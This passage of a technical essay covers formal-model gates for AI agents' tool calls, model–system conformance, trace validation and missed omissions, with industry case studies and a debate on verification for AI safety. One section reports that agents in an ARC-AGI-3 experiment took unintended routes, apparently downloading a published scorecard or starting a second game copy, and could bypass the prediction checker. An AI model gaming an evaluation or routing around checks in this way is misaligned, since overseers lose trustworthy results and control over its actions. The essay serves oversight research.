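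False refusal rates are also reported in different units. Tether's 2.3 and 5.0 per cent are shares of runs, whereas Althoubi's 7.0 per cent is a share of individual commands. If wrong refusals were independent, a run of 20 valid commands would have about a 23 per cent chance (0.93²⁰) of avoiding them all. But they cluster on certain programs, so the gate would rarely block some agents wrongly and would constantly block others. Soteria reports completion, safe success, conformance, violations and cost, but not false refusals.

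Althoubi's remedy is to treat certain and uncertain checks differently. The syntax and program checks never refused a valid command, so they can block, while a doubtful option produces only a warning. For an agent that can do lasting harm, the gate should also take into account how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly refusing or approving a file listing wastes a second. Wrongly approving a payment or an email to an outsider is much worse than wrongly refusing it, so when the result of a check is uncertain, the gate should refuse or ask for confirmation, however often the agent repeats the request.

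## Keeping the model in step with the real system

A gate can apply every rule correctly and still allow a leak if the tools no longer behave as modelled. Suppose the calendar software's vendor adds a feature that copies meeting emails to the recipient's assistant. When the calendar agent emails Bob about a confidential meeting he is attending, his assistant, who is not attending, also receives the details. The Alloy check still passes because `send_email` reaches only one person in the model, and the gate still allows the email because Bob is on the list of attendees.

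Conformance is agreement between the behaviour a model allows and the behaviour of the real system. Drift is the loss of conformance over time, and it can happen quickly. In *Yet more code conformance checking*, an engineer on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, describes using TLA+ to find a bug in a Bitcoin-backed token that an attacker could have exploited for millions. The team fixed the code and verified the model, and the engineer went through the model with the lead developer. A couple of weeks later, somebody adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug. The model still passed its checks, because nobody had changed it. A manual security review caught the problem at the last minute.

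### Conformance in two directions

Let M be the set of runs the model allows and R the set of runs the real system can produce. For an agent, R covers the agent, the gate and the tools working together. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, separates two requirements:

- R ⊆ M: the model allows everything the system does.
- M ⊆ R: the system can do everything the model allows.

A safety check on the model M applies to the real system if every real run is also in M. In that case, if no run in M leaks private data, no real run does either. The copied email breaks this condition because M contains no run in which one call reaches two people.

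The second inclusion matters for claims about what the agent can do. The `useful` predicate showed that the modelled agent can move a meeting and tell Bob. If the calendar software starts requiring the organiser's approval for every move, the real agent may never do both. Davis notes that a correct system doesn't always need this second inclusion. A cautious model might assume that any tool call can fail, and there is no harm if some calls never fail.

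The first inclusion, that the model contains every real run, is easy to satisfy on its own because a model that allows everything satisfies it. But that model would fail its safety checks. The difficulty is finding a model that includes the real behaviour and still excludes the bad behaviour. Testing can show that either inclusion fails, but it can rarely prove that one holds.

### Trace validation

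Trace validation tests the first inclusion. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024), in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, divide it into four steps:

1. Each part of the system logs the relevant events as it runs.
2. A program merges the logs into one.
3. From the merged log, the model checker works out T, the set of all runs consistent with what the log recorded.
4. It tests whether T ∩ M is empty. If it is, the model allows no run that could have produced this log.

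In the repaired calendar model, changing an event's title withdraws the user's confirmation. If a log still records the old four-step leak, ending with an email that gives Bob the new, private title, then T ∩ M is empty, because the model does not allow that email. The gate may have failed to withdraw the confirmation, or the user may have knowingly agreed to disclose the private title, although the model is built on the assumption that this never happens. Somebody has to investigate before deciding whether to fix the software or the model.

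Logs are usually incomplete, so T can contain many runs that fit the same log. If the calendar's log omits title changes, T also includes a run in which the title never changed. The model allows that run, so the trace passes and a wrong title change goes unnoticed. Logging less makes validation easier, but it can let more faults through.

A trace also covers only what happened. If a deviation affects one run in a thousand, a thousand independent traces have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of it.

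### Test generation

Test generation starts from the model instead. The model checker explores every state within a bound and writes out a graph in which the points are states and the arrows are actions. A program selects paths through the graph and turns each into a test with inputs and expected results. The test software then makes the real system follow the path and compares the outcome with the expected results.

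This is hard if the tester can't control some of the system's behaviour, such as when a server starts an election. It also leaves forbidden behaviour untested. Paths through the repaired calendar model never include an email sent based on an outdated confirmation, so a gate that wrongly allowed one would pass every generated test. The tester has to add the forbidden call and check that the gate refuses it.

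A deterministic function has only one possible run for each input, so the two directions are nearly the same. If that run matches the model, the function can't do anything else for that input.

### MongoDB's ten weeks of trace-checking

Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) describe in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* how the database company MongoDB tried both methods, each on a different product. They hoped to develop models and code side by side and to check continuously that the two agreed.

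Davis and Schvimer tried trace validation on the main database server, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Customers usually run it on three machines. One, the leader, accepts new data, and the others copy its log of changes. A change is committed once a majority of the machines have it. The two engineers chose an existing 345-line TLA+ model of how each machine learns which changes are committed.

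They added code to the server that logged the model's variables whenever one of the model's actions occurred. To put events in a definite order, they ran all three machines' software on one computer and made each process wait for the clock to advance by a millisecond before logging. A Python script merged the logs into a sequence of states for TLC to test.

Getting the logging right took about a month. The server does many things at once and locks different pieces of data separately, so the variables are hard to capture at a single moment. Waiting for more locks could freeze the server, while releasing one too early could let other machines react to a change before the log recorded it.

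The traces then failed to match the model, which treats a change of leader as a single step. In the code, the old leader steps down before the new one takes over. The engineers had knowingly accepted this simplification because the model wasn't about elections. They tried to hide the difference with a script that marked the old leader as a follower as soon as another machine reported becoming leader. According to Davis, this never worked, and when they decided to make the model more realistic, they had no time left.

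Another mismatch appeared in a randomised test that produced 2,683 events. TLC rejected the trace after only four steps, leaving nearly all of it unchecked. The server was counting newly added machines towards the majority before they had stored their data durably. The team already knew about this fault, but detecting it showed that the method could find real ones.

Davis and colleagues list four ways to deal with a mismatch: fix the system, avoid the behaviour in tests, change the model, or alter the trace so that the system appears to conform. They used the last three, but worried that altering traces could hide real bugs. Changing the model meant adding or rewriting 252 of its 345 lines, which increased its state space from 42,034 to 371,368 states and the time for a full check from two seconds to 14 minutes.

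The engineers stopped after ten weeks. They had checked traces from five handwritten tests, and one passed, though Davis later wrote that the traces never matched. They stopped partly because of the merged election steps, but also because work on the locks had taken much of the time, TLC was too slow on traces of thousands of events, and they estimated that each further model would take nearly as much work as the first.

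Similar simplifications are common. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports gaps between model and code in several well-known projects. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, the code carries out one protocol step as several concurrent operations, so a model of the protocol alone cannot expose faults that depend on how those operations interleave.

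### 4,913 generated tests

Hirschhorn tried test generation on a mobile phone database that lets users make changes offline. When the phones reconnect, they and the server have to resolve conflicting changes in the same way. MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go while the phones kept the old C++ code, so the rules for resolving conflicts would soon be implemented twice.

The hardest part was a set of 21 rules for merging changes to lists, which took up about 1,000 lines of C++. Hirschhorn translated them into TLA+ by hand in two weeks. TLC found his mistakes along the way, then crashed because the rules could call each other forever when one user swapped two items and another moved one. The C++ code had the same fault, which extensive randomised testing had missed, and the team decided to drop the swap operation.

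He then limited the model to three participants, each making one change to a list of three items. TLC found 30,184 states and 4,913 complete runs, and a program turned each run into a C++ test. In a simplified example with two participants, the list starts as 1, 2, 3. One participant changes the third item to 4 while the other deletes the second, and both must end up with the list 1, 4.

The generated tests exercised every branch of the merging code, meaning every outcome of every "if":

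| Tests | Branches exercised, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million runs with random inputs | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 (100%) |

All the generated tests passed, and the project took one engineer four weeks. As in the search-tree experiment, faults can remain despite full coverage. Because Hirschhorn copied the model from the code, any misunderstanding of what users want would appear in both. Davis and colleagues point out that rules that emptied the list after every conflict would also make all the copies agree.

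The second experiment was easier because the code was short and deterministic, had clear inputs and outputs, and closely matched the model. MongoDB has since used the method on WiredTiger, the software that stores data on each machine, which is larger but also has a clear boundary. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes the work. A modified version of TLC lists every reachable state of a WiredTiger model with two stored items and two transactions, and a tool converts paths through those states into sequences of calls to the storage engine. Generating and running the 87,143 tests takes about 40 minutes. MongoDB's model of transactions across many machines relies on the storage engine behaving as the WiredTiger model describes, and the tests check whether it does.

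### Microsoft brings the model to the code

Trace validation can also succeed on an existing system. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes applying it to a Microsoft platform for tamper-proof records. The platform's developers merge an average of 16 sets of changes a week, so a one-time comparison would soon have been out of date. Trace validation is now one of the automatic tests run on code changes.

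Before this work, the team had little confidence that the model matched the code. Different people maintained the model and the code, and they understood the protocol differently. The team had fixed safety violations that existed only in the model, and the code contained bugs that checking the model could not find.

The project uncovered six serious faults in how the servers agree on a shared log:

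| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| A server could become leader without a majority in every active group. | 48 hours of model checking on 128 processor cores |
| A leader could commit an earlier leader's entries too soon. | People comparing the code with the model |
| A leader could commit data after a follower's refusal. | Trace validation, then simulation of the corrected model |
| A follower could delete committed entries. | Investigation of traces that the model did not allow |
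| A follower could acknowledge more entries than it had just received. | Trace validation during work on the previous fault |
| A departing server could stop responding too early. | Simulation, after the team made the model more realistic |

In the third case, when a follower refused an update, the code could reduce the leader's record of that follower's progress, but the model left the record unchanged. The team changed one line of the model to match the code and ran a simulation, which produced a 34-state counterexample to one of the main safety properties. They turned the counterexample into an ordinary test and confirmed that the real system had the fault. Changing a model to fit the system is therefore safe only if someone then rechecks the properties.

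Existing tests had already triggered the fourth fault without failing, because they checked for errors only at chosen points, whereas trace validation compares every recorded state with the model. The first repair for the second fault also passed all the tests. Months later, after trace validation had led to a more accurate model, a simulation showed that the repair itself could violate safety.

Adding the logging took about a day, but getting most of the traces to pass took two engineer-months, including work on TLC itself. One improvement made TLC search depth-first, following one possible run as far as it could instead of enumerating them all. A trace passes if at least one run is in both T and M, so this cut the time to validate a trace from about an hour to less than a second.

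Much of the difference from MongoDB comes from the model's level of detail. The Microsoft team's model of the agreement protocol has 1,134 lines, compared with 2,174 in the implementation. MongoDB's 345-line model described one aspect of tens of thousands of lines of replication code. A model half as long as the code saves an overseer much less effort. But the Microsoft team also wrote a 375-line model of what the system's users can observe, which they could validate through the public interface in about one engineer-week, without touching the source code.

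### Small reference models and checks in production

Amazon kept its models small by describing only the results its software should return. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes ShardStore, the software that stores data on the disks behind Amazon's S3 storage service. ShardStore tracks data with an elaborate structure designed for speed, while its reference model is a simple lookup table that should return the same results. Test software sends the same random sequence of operations to both and reports any difference, then shortens the sequence to show which operations cause it.

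The reference models' code was on average about 1 per cent the size of the code for the components they describe. The whole approach, which also covers crashes and concurrent operations, found 16 bugs. Amazon runs its checks on hundreds of millions of scenarios before each deployment, so they should catch a change that breaks conformance before it reaches customers.

The models are written in Rust, the same language as ShardStore, so ordinary developers can update them. At the time of the article, developers had written 18 per cent of the specifications. According to the slides for *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, a third of the engineers had written models or checks. Developers can also use a reference model in place of the real component when they test other parts of a system. This gives them another reason to keep the model current, because an outdated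 one can make those tests fail.

Developers can keep comparing a system with its model after deployment. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a tool that Amazon built in 2023 to check logs against models written in P. It works on logs from both tests and production, but only after the events have happened. Datadog, which sells system-monitoring software, built a similar tool, FETCh, for TLA+. Couvrat (2026) reports in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* that continuous comparison with production behaviour uncovered a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

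Production data can also reveal problems that the model's variables don't cover. Keles, Menon and colleagues, in *Closing the verification loop*, had a coding agent write a replacement for the database Redis, and added TLA+ specifications and other checks as they found errors. When they gave the replacement the same traffic as the original, it was about as fast but used eight times as much memory. The agent then cut memory use by 87 per cent.

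Even a model designed for trace validation can become outdated. The project behind etcd, a database that coordinates clusters of computers, published such a model for its version of Raft, a protocol by which servers elect a leader and agree on a log. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026), by the software-testing company Antithesis, describes that model as out of date. The company used an AI system to write new models of two Raft libraries, then corrected bugs and revised the models until every test run conformed. Those models will also need updating when the libraries change.

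### Tools and rules that change without notice

Microsoft's and Amazon's engineers control both the model and the code, so a change to the code can automatically trigger a comparison of the two. But an agent's developers often use tools run by other companies. The calendar's supplier can change `send_email` without any change appearing in the developers' own code.

Replacing the agent's language model is less of a problem, because the domain model doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. But a new language model may call tools in orders that the old one never used, so traces from the old agent give less assurance that the domain model matches the real system.

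The gate can at least record each tool's published description and, if the description changes, block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. To catch changes in behaviour that aren't reflected in the description, developers can generate tests from the domain model and run them every night on a test account. Tools are more like MongoDB's storage engine than its server because they accept a fixed set of calls, but their suppliers may not provide a safe place to test them.

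Other people also change the calendar. If Carol moves a meeting between two of the agent's calls, the gate may report a mismatch even though every tool works as modelled. The developers could add an action to the model for other people's changes, or check each call separately. The Internet Computer's engineer chose the second approach. The checker tests only whether the model allows a step from the state recorded before it to the state recorded after it, and ignores whatever happened between recorded steps. It also assumes that the state before the step was legitimate, so the engineer calls the method best-effort and not really sound.

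Merged steps can cause the same problem for an agent as for MongoDB. Suppose `update_event` changes a meeting and then notifies its attendees, and the model treats both as one action. The calendar software may not send the messages until a minute later. Until then, the meeting has a new time that the attendees haven't been told about, and the user may move it again. If the model leaves out this state, it cannot show whether Bob might receive the two messages in the wrong order. Merz, Cirstea and colleagues (2024) observe in *Validating Traces of Distributed Systems Against TLA+ Specifications* that real programs usually take much finer steps than their models.

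Comparing tool results with predictions cannot detect a change in the rules. Suppose an airline shortens its free cancellation period from 24 hours to 12. The booking tools still work and every prediction is correct, but the gate still enforces the 24-hour rule. To prevent this, somebody must be responsible for linking each formal rule to the policy clause it came from and reviewing the rule whenever the clause changes.

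### An agent that stops when its prediction fails

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov tested an agent that writes a Python program to predict how each action will change a game's screen, then compares each prediction with the result. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. Software can compare the program with the real game much as it would compare a specification with a real system, although TLC could not search the program.

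The system compares the program's predictions with real observations at two points. The agent is told to run a verifier after each change to the program, to test whether the program still reproduces everything observed so far. When the agent has a plan, a separate program called the plan executor performs the actions one at a time and compares the predicted screen with the real one after each. At the first mismatch, it stops and saves a record of it, which the agent's instructions describe as an error to resolve before going on.

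With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58 per cent on a measure of its efficiency relative to human players. These results don't show how much comparing the program with observations helped, because Rodionov had not yet run a clean test without that step. On one game, the agent completed no levels in 1,586 actions. Rodionov suggests that the agent may sometimes settle on a wrong model too early and keep refining it instead of considering alternatives. A mismatch shows that the program is wrong somewhere, but the agent can pass the verifier by adding a special case for that one observation. Rodionov therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with simpler general rules.

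The agent could also bypass the plan executor, because it had direct access to the game. It was instructed to use the executor, but nothing enforced this. In earlier versions of the experiment, agents had found other unintended routes. One appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or related material, and another to have started a second copy of the game. Rodionov closed those routes but left direct access to the game open. For an agent that handles real email, the gate should hold the passwords and access keys for the tools, so that no call can reach a tool without first going through the comparison.

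### What a correct prediction can hide

The games suit this method unusually well because they are deterministic and the executor can compare the whole screen. A real tool's response contains details that nobody can predict, such as ID numbers and the exact time of a change. The gate has to ignore those details and check the rest of the response, for example that the meeting now starts at 3 p.m. and has the same attendees as before. False alarms will keep stopping the agent if the prediction is too exact, but drift will go unnoticed if it is too loose.

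The comparison also comes after the action. In a game, the agent has wasted a move by the time the executor detects a mismatch. If an email has gone to the wrong person, the gate can stop the next one but can't recall the first. Tests on a dummy account are therefore more useful than a comparison during real work for actions that can't be undone.

A correct result confirms the model only for the calls the agent has made. If the agent has never cancelled a recurring meeting, a thousand successful updates are little evidence of what cancellation does. A faulty or compromised tool can also return the expected answer while doing something else, and the gate will accept that answer unless it can check another source, such as a second tool that reads the calendar afterwards.

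The comparison would miss the copied email at the start of this section, because the tool returned "sent" before the supplier added the feature and still does. A nightly test could catch the change if the test account included a dummy colleague with a dummy assistant and the test checked both mailboxes, but the developers would first have to think of assistants.

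## Finding what the model leaves out

A correct model becomes wrong when a calendar supplier starts copying emails to assistants. A model can also be incomplete from the start. Suppose Bob's address has always belonged to a shared mailbox that two of his colleagues also read. Every log shows one email to one permitted address, and every trace passes validation, even though the colleagues read the details of a meeting they don't attend.

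This is an omission, something relevant to safety that the model or its properties never contained. Conformance tests are poor at finding omissions because they compare the system with the model using the model's own variables, and no variable here records who reads a mailbox. Omissions come in four main kinds:

| Kind of omission | Calendar example | Could a log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | The agent moves the meeting to a time when the user is on a flight. | It shows the move, but the model allows the move, so the trace passes. |
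| Missing action | The agent uses `update_event` to add Bob to the medical appointment. The model has no action that changes who attends. | Yes, if it records attendees. |
| False assumption about the environment | One address reaches one person. | Only if somebody logs who reads the mailbox. |
| Effect below the model's level of detail | The gate checks that Bob attends the meeting, and Carol removes him just before the email leaves. The model treats the check and the email as one step. | Only if it records the two steps separately. |

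The missing action is especially awkward because it defeats the purpose of the privacy rule. Once Bob counts as an attendee of the appointment, the rule lets the agent send him everything about it.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Some software has been verified far more thoroughly than an office assistant is ever likely to be. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several servers and is between 20,000 and 54,000 lines long. Their developers had machine-checked proofs about the code itself, which are much stronger than a bounded check of a design.

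The researchers spent more than eight months looking for faults. They read the code, specifications and documentation to identify each system's assumptions, then tried to violate them. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also checked for faults already known from unverified systems.

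They found 16 faults, none in the protocols the proofs covered. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, treated one read from the network as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived. It also used line breaks to separate commands, so a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first. Chapar's servers were written for a reliable network but sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them.

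Two faults were in specifications. A test in Chapar was meant to check that a user who sees a post can also see its photo, but it checked for the post twice and so always passed. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did discard duplicate requests, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable that feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a fault, because their definition of correctness did not include the requirement. They added a comment to the code to say so. Whether or not the gap counts as a fault, anyone who assumed that the specification included the usual guarantee faced the same risk.

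The remaining three faults were in the verification tools. When IronFleet's prover crashed, its build tool reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. Konnov (2026) writes in *Who checks the model checkers?* that developers were still finding non-trivial bugs in the TLA+ checkers TLC and Apalache in early 2026. His project generates random specifications, runs both checkers on them and looks for disagreements.

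The absence of protocol faults is good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults among 555 bugs, with at least one in each system. The comparison is loose, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users than the verified ones. But the location of the 16 faults suggests looking first at the gate's equivalent of a shim layer, which is the code that turns a tool call into a model action and the tool's reply into a new state. The model checker does not check this code, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

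### KRACK: two sound proofs and a gap between them

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read traffic on Wi-Fi networks protected by WPA2, then the standard security protocol. Their attack, KRACK, was a shock because in 2005 researchers had published a proof, apparently a correct one, that WPA2's handshake was secure.

The handshake is an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on an encryption key. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message as an acknowledgement. From then on, it encrypts each packet using the key and the current value of the counter. In simplified form, if m is the message, k the key and n the counter, the encrypted packet is

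c = m ⊕ S(k, n)

where S produces a string of random-looking bits and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, so that combining with the same string twice cancels out. The scheme is safe as long as the device never uses the same n twice with the same k.

The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to zero, and its next packets reuse counter values it has already used. For two packets with the same k and n,

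c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The unknown string has cancelled out, so an attacker who can guess the first message can work out the second.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) why the proofs didn't rule this out. The 2005 analysis showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. KRACK doesn't reveal the key, so that result still holds. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats. Nobody seems to have checked whether the handshake guaranteed this. The model of the handshake covered agreeing on a key but not installing it, so it couldn't represent a device installing the same key twice.

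Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to KRACK, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the same two researchers found attacks that got around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show KRACK. It included key installation, the encryption of data and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security but helped with some of the attacks. They also had to let the modelled attacker exploit a repeated counter value. Models of this kind usually assume that an attacker without the key can never break the encryption, so the repetition would otherwise have done no harm. Their model reproduced the attacks when it had no countermeasures, and they could prove that the keys stay secret with certain later ones.

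Adding only the missing action would not have exposed KRACK, because the assumption of perfect encryption would still have hidden the damage. An agent's domain model can have the same problem if different people check its parts. One team may show that the gate never emails private data, while another shows that the document store shares files only with people on a project. If the agent can add people to projects, private data could still leak even though both results are correct.

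### Raft: a proved protocol and faulty programs

Raft, the protocol that etcd uses, has a handwritten proof, a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof. But *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (Lim, 2026) reports that Antithesis has found faults in every Raft implementation it has tested. In the test, three servers received random commands while the network between them failed and recovered, and each server kept a running fingerprint of the commands it had carried out. The fingerprints should have matched after the same number of commands, but sometimes they differed.

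The post examines three faults in HashiCorp's widely used version of Raft. The most serious came from behavior too detailed for the specification to include. Raft divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each, and a leader labels every log entry with its term. The protocol assumes a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. HashiCorp's programmers made an exception for heartbeats, the regular messages that show a leader is still running, and handled them separately to save time.

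Suppose server A is still acting as leader of term 7 after B has won term 8. A client sends A a command. While A is preparing the log entry, B's heartbeat arrives and raises A's record of the current term to 8. A then labels its entry with term 8 and sends it out. B, the real leader of term 8, may have put a different entry at the same position in the log. The servers cannot detect that one of the two entries is invalid, so they can permanently store different data. This fits the observation in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* that specifications rarely model the many optimisations in real systems.

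HashiCorp's other two faults involved features outside the TLA+ specification. In one, a server could get stuck while handing over leadership and later, if re-elected, refuse all requests. The second involved snapshots, the compressed copies of data that a leader sends to a server that has fallen far behind. The Raft paper says in prose that the receiver must in some cases discard its old log. HashiCorp's code didn't, and the server could keep requesting snapshots forever.

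Antithesis later used an AI system to produce Raft models to try to close such gaps. The models describe the actual designs of HashiCorp's and etcd's Raft libraries, including handovers and snapshots. The engineers alternated between model checking, testing the real code and attempting a proof, and each activity exposed faults in the code or gaps in the model. They continued until the model was provable and consistent with every test run.

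The proof covers behaviour that the tests miss, while the tests help confirm that the proof applies to the real system. However, Antithesis restricts its claim to the features it modelled, and the properties it lists are safety properties, such as never having two leaders in one term. HashiCorp's last two faults, getting stuck during a handover and requesting snapshots endlessly, violate no safety property, so those proofs alone would not rule them out.

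### When no single step is wrong

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* has a section on what formal specification is not good for. It describes "sustained emergent performance degradation", a problem Amazon's engineers could not model at all. For example, a server slows down for a moment, and its clients stop waiting and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. The system hasn't deadlocked and still makes some progress, but it is effectively unavailable to customers.

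Amazon's engineers could specify a maximum response time in TLA+, but their disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee one, so the property would be unrealistic. The engineers also considered a slowdown an error only if it was long and severe. In 2015 they knew of no feasible way to model a system so that a tool could predict such slowdowns.

Agents can produce similar loops. If Bob also has a calendar agent, and it prefers mornings, it may move the meeting back to 10 a.m. every time the user's agent moves it to 3 p.m. Each update is permitted, and the required emails follow. The model could include both agents, but the harm depends on how often they move the meeting, and a sensible rule would have to tolerate one or two rounds. Having the gate limit updates per hour is cruder than improving the model, but more useful.

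### Looking for omissions

Hazard analysis such as STPA helps find missing properties because it starts from what people could lose instead of what the tools do. Asking the user what would make a rescheduled meeting a disaster should bring up the flight fairly quickly. Amazon's engineers make assumptions explicit by first writing down everything that must go right, including what they rely on from the environment, such as a working channel delivering its messages. They then add an action to the model for everything that could go wrong, from a disk error to a human operator's mistake. Doing this for the calendar would mean writing down the assumption that an email reaches only the person it names, which somebody might then question.

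Past incidents are another source, including other companies' incidents. The modeller writes the incident as a sequence of the model's actions and sees what happens:

- If the sequence can't be written, the model lacks an action or a detail. KRACK could not be written in the 2005 model.
- If the model forbids the sequence, the model was right, and the gate or the tools failed to follow it.
- If the model allows the sequence and no property fails, a property is missing.
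- If a property does fail, the earlier check should have found the problem, and its bound was probably too small.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses formal methods to determine whether KRACK and other Wi-Fi attacks were possible because an implementation broke a required property or because the list of required properties was insufficient.

Developers can inject faults on a test account without waiting for an incident. They can make `update_event` succeed but report a failure, deliver an email twice or change the attendees between two calls. The Raft test suggests judging the outcome by comparing end results without consulting the model. For the calendar, a program could open every test mailbox afterwards and list who received what. Such tests can also expose mistakes in the checking software. *Autonomous Testing of etcd's Robustness* describes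 how etcd's developers ran simulated faults against their database and found new bugs in it, as well as a flaw in the model their own checker used.

The gate can provide some protection against omissions nobody has found yet if it refuses every call it cannot match to an action in the model. A missing action then causes a refused call instead of an unchecked one, and developers can use the log of refusals to decide what to model next. The same default should apply to arguments. If the model covers only changes of time, the gate should refuse an `update_event` call that changes anything else, which would stop the agent from adding Bob to the appointment. The agent will fail at some harmless tasks until the model covers them. Refusal by default doesn't protect against missing properties, and it would not help with the shared mailbox, because that email exactly matches a permitted action.

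### Deleting one condition at a time

The seven-line change to IronFleet is an example of what Fonseca and colleagues call negative testing, a more systematic way of breaking a model on purpose. If the changed code still passes verification, either the broken part was unnecessary or the specification is missing something. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code until it found a version that no longer discarded duplicates but still passed. This took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered. A small domain model has few enough conditions that a modeller can delete each in turn.

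The repaired model covers one event and one recipient, and allows the agent to email a title to Bob once the user has confirmed it. It has five preconditions and a rule that changing the title withdraws the confirmation. The table shows how deleting each of these affects the check for leaks.

| Deleted condition | Check for leaks |
|---|---|
| Create the event only if it does not exist yet. | Passes |
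| Confirm the title only if the event exists. | Passes |
| Confirm the title only if it is harmless. | Fails after 4 steps |
| Change the title only if the event exists. | Passes |
| Changing the title withdraws the confirmation. | Fails after 4 steps |
| Email Bob only after a confirmation. | Fails after 3 steps |

Only three of the six deletions produce a leak, and each of the others needs an explanation.

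Deleting the condition "confirm the title only if the event exists" lets the user approve a title before there is one. The agent could then create the event with a private title and leak it. The check still passes, because every new event in the model starts with a harmless title. In reality, the user could ask for an event called "STD treatment" from the start. The modeller should therefore add a fifth action that creates an event with a private title, allowed if ¬made, with the effect made′ ∧ private′. The full model remains safe and still has four reachable states, but deleting the condition now produces a leak in three steps: the user confirms, the agent creates the event with a private title, and the agent emails Bob.

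Deleting the condition "create the event only if it does not exist yet" lets the agent create the same appointment repeatedly. No property forbids this, and the model can't express one that would, because *made* is either true or false and so can't count creations. If the modeller adds a counter n that goes up with every creation, and the invariant n ≤ 1, the model without the condition violates the invariant after two steps.

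The last one is harmless because the calendar software rejects a change to an event that doesn't exist, so this precondition only describes the tool's behavior and adds no protection. Including the new action's precondition, there are now seven conditions to delete, and the checks detect six of the deletions.

So the test revealed an action and a property missing from a model with four actions. But it can only reveal omissions related to what the model already contains. No deletion could have revealed the shared mailbox, because nothing in this model refers to mailboxes.

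### The dispute over open-ended domains

Some critics think the important omissions can never be filled in. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) criticises the guaranteed safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues and a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. His central point is that proofs are about symbols, not physical systems. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and verification did not address the rest.

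He then argues that the models needed for the worst threats are out of reach. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state accurately enough. A customer who receives a proof about a machine, or about a chatbot on somebody else's server, also can't tell whether the proof describes the one they are using. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

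Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs but not, in the near term, with modelling. The prediction about modelling has not held up for software, because an AI system wrote the Raft models from the code. But those models describe programs, whose rules are all written down, so they give no reason to expect a complete model of a human body.

One reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* is that the post argues against a stronger claim than anyone needs. Proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no simulation of the body, because the machine only has to compare sequences. In the same discussion, Omohundro accepts many of the specific objections but argues that engineers can design systems so that their safety is verifiable, and don't have to verify whatever already exists.

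Another participant in that discussion points out where this reply stops working. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet, one would need a property that covers every way the program might affect anything else, including ways nobody knows about.

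The narrow reply is right about what small models can prove, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the properties rather than building the model. The synthesiser's check is easy because it covers only the pathogens on its list. Narrow properties are therefore useful mainly against harms that people can name in advance.

### An agent with a shell or a browser

Dickson's objection is weakest against rules about a computer's own boundaries. A gate that watches system calls, as Tether does, can enforce "no sensitive file leaves this machine" on any program a shell agent runs, at least for data it can trace. Refusal by default also has to work at the level of system calls, because a model whose only action is "run a command" would allow every command.

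The rule doesn't cover what the agent produces. A coding agent could keep every file where it belongs and still write a faulty program that a hospital installs. To rule out that harm, someone has to state what the program should do and check it separately. Even then, the model may leave out the program's effects on other systems and on patients. Dickson is largely right about this part of a shell agent's work.

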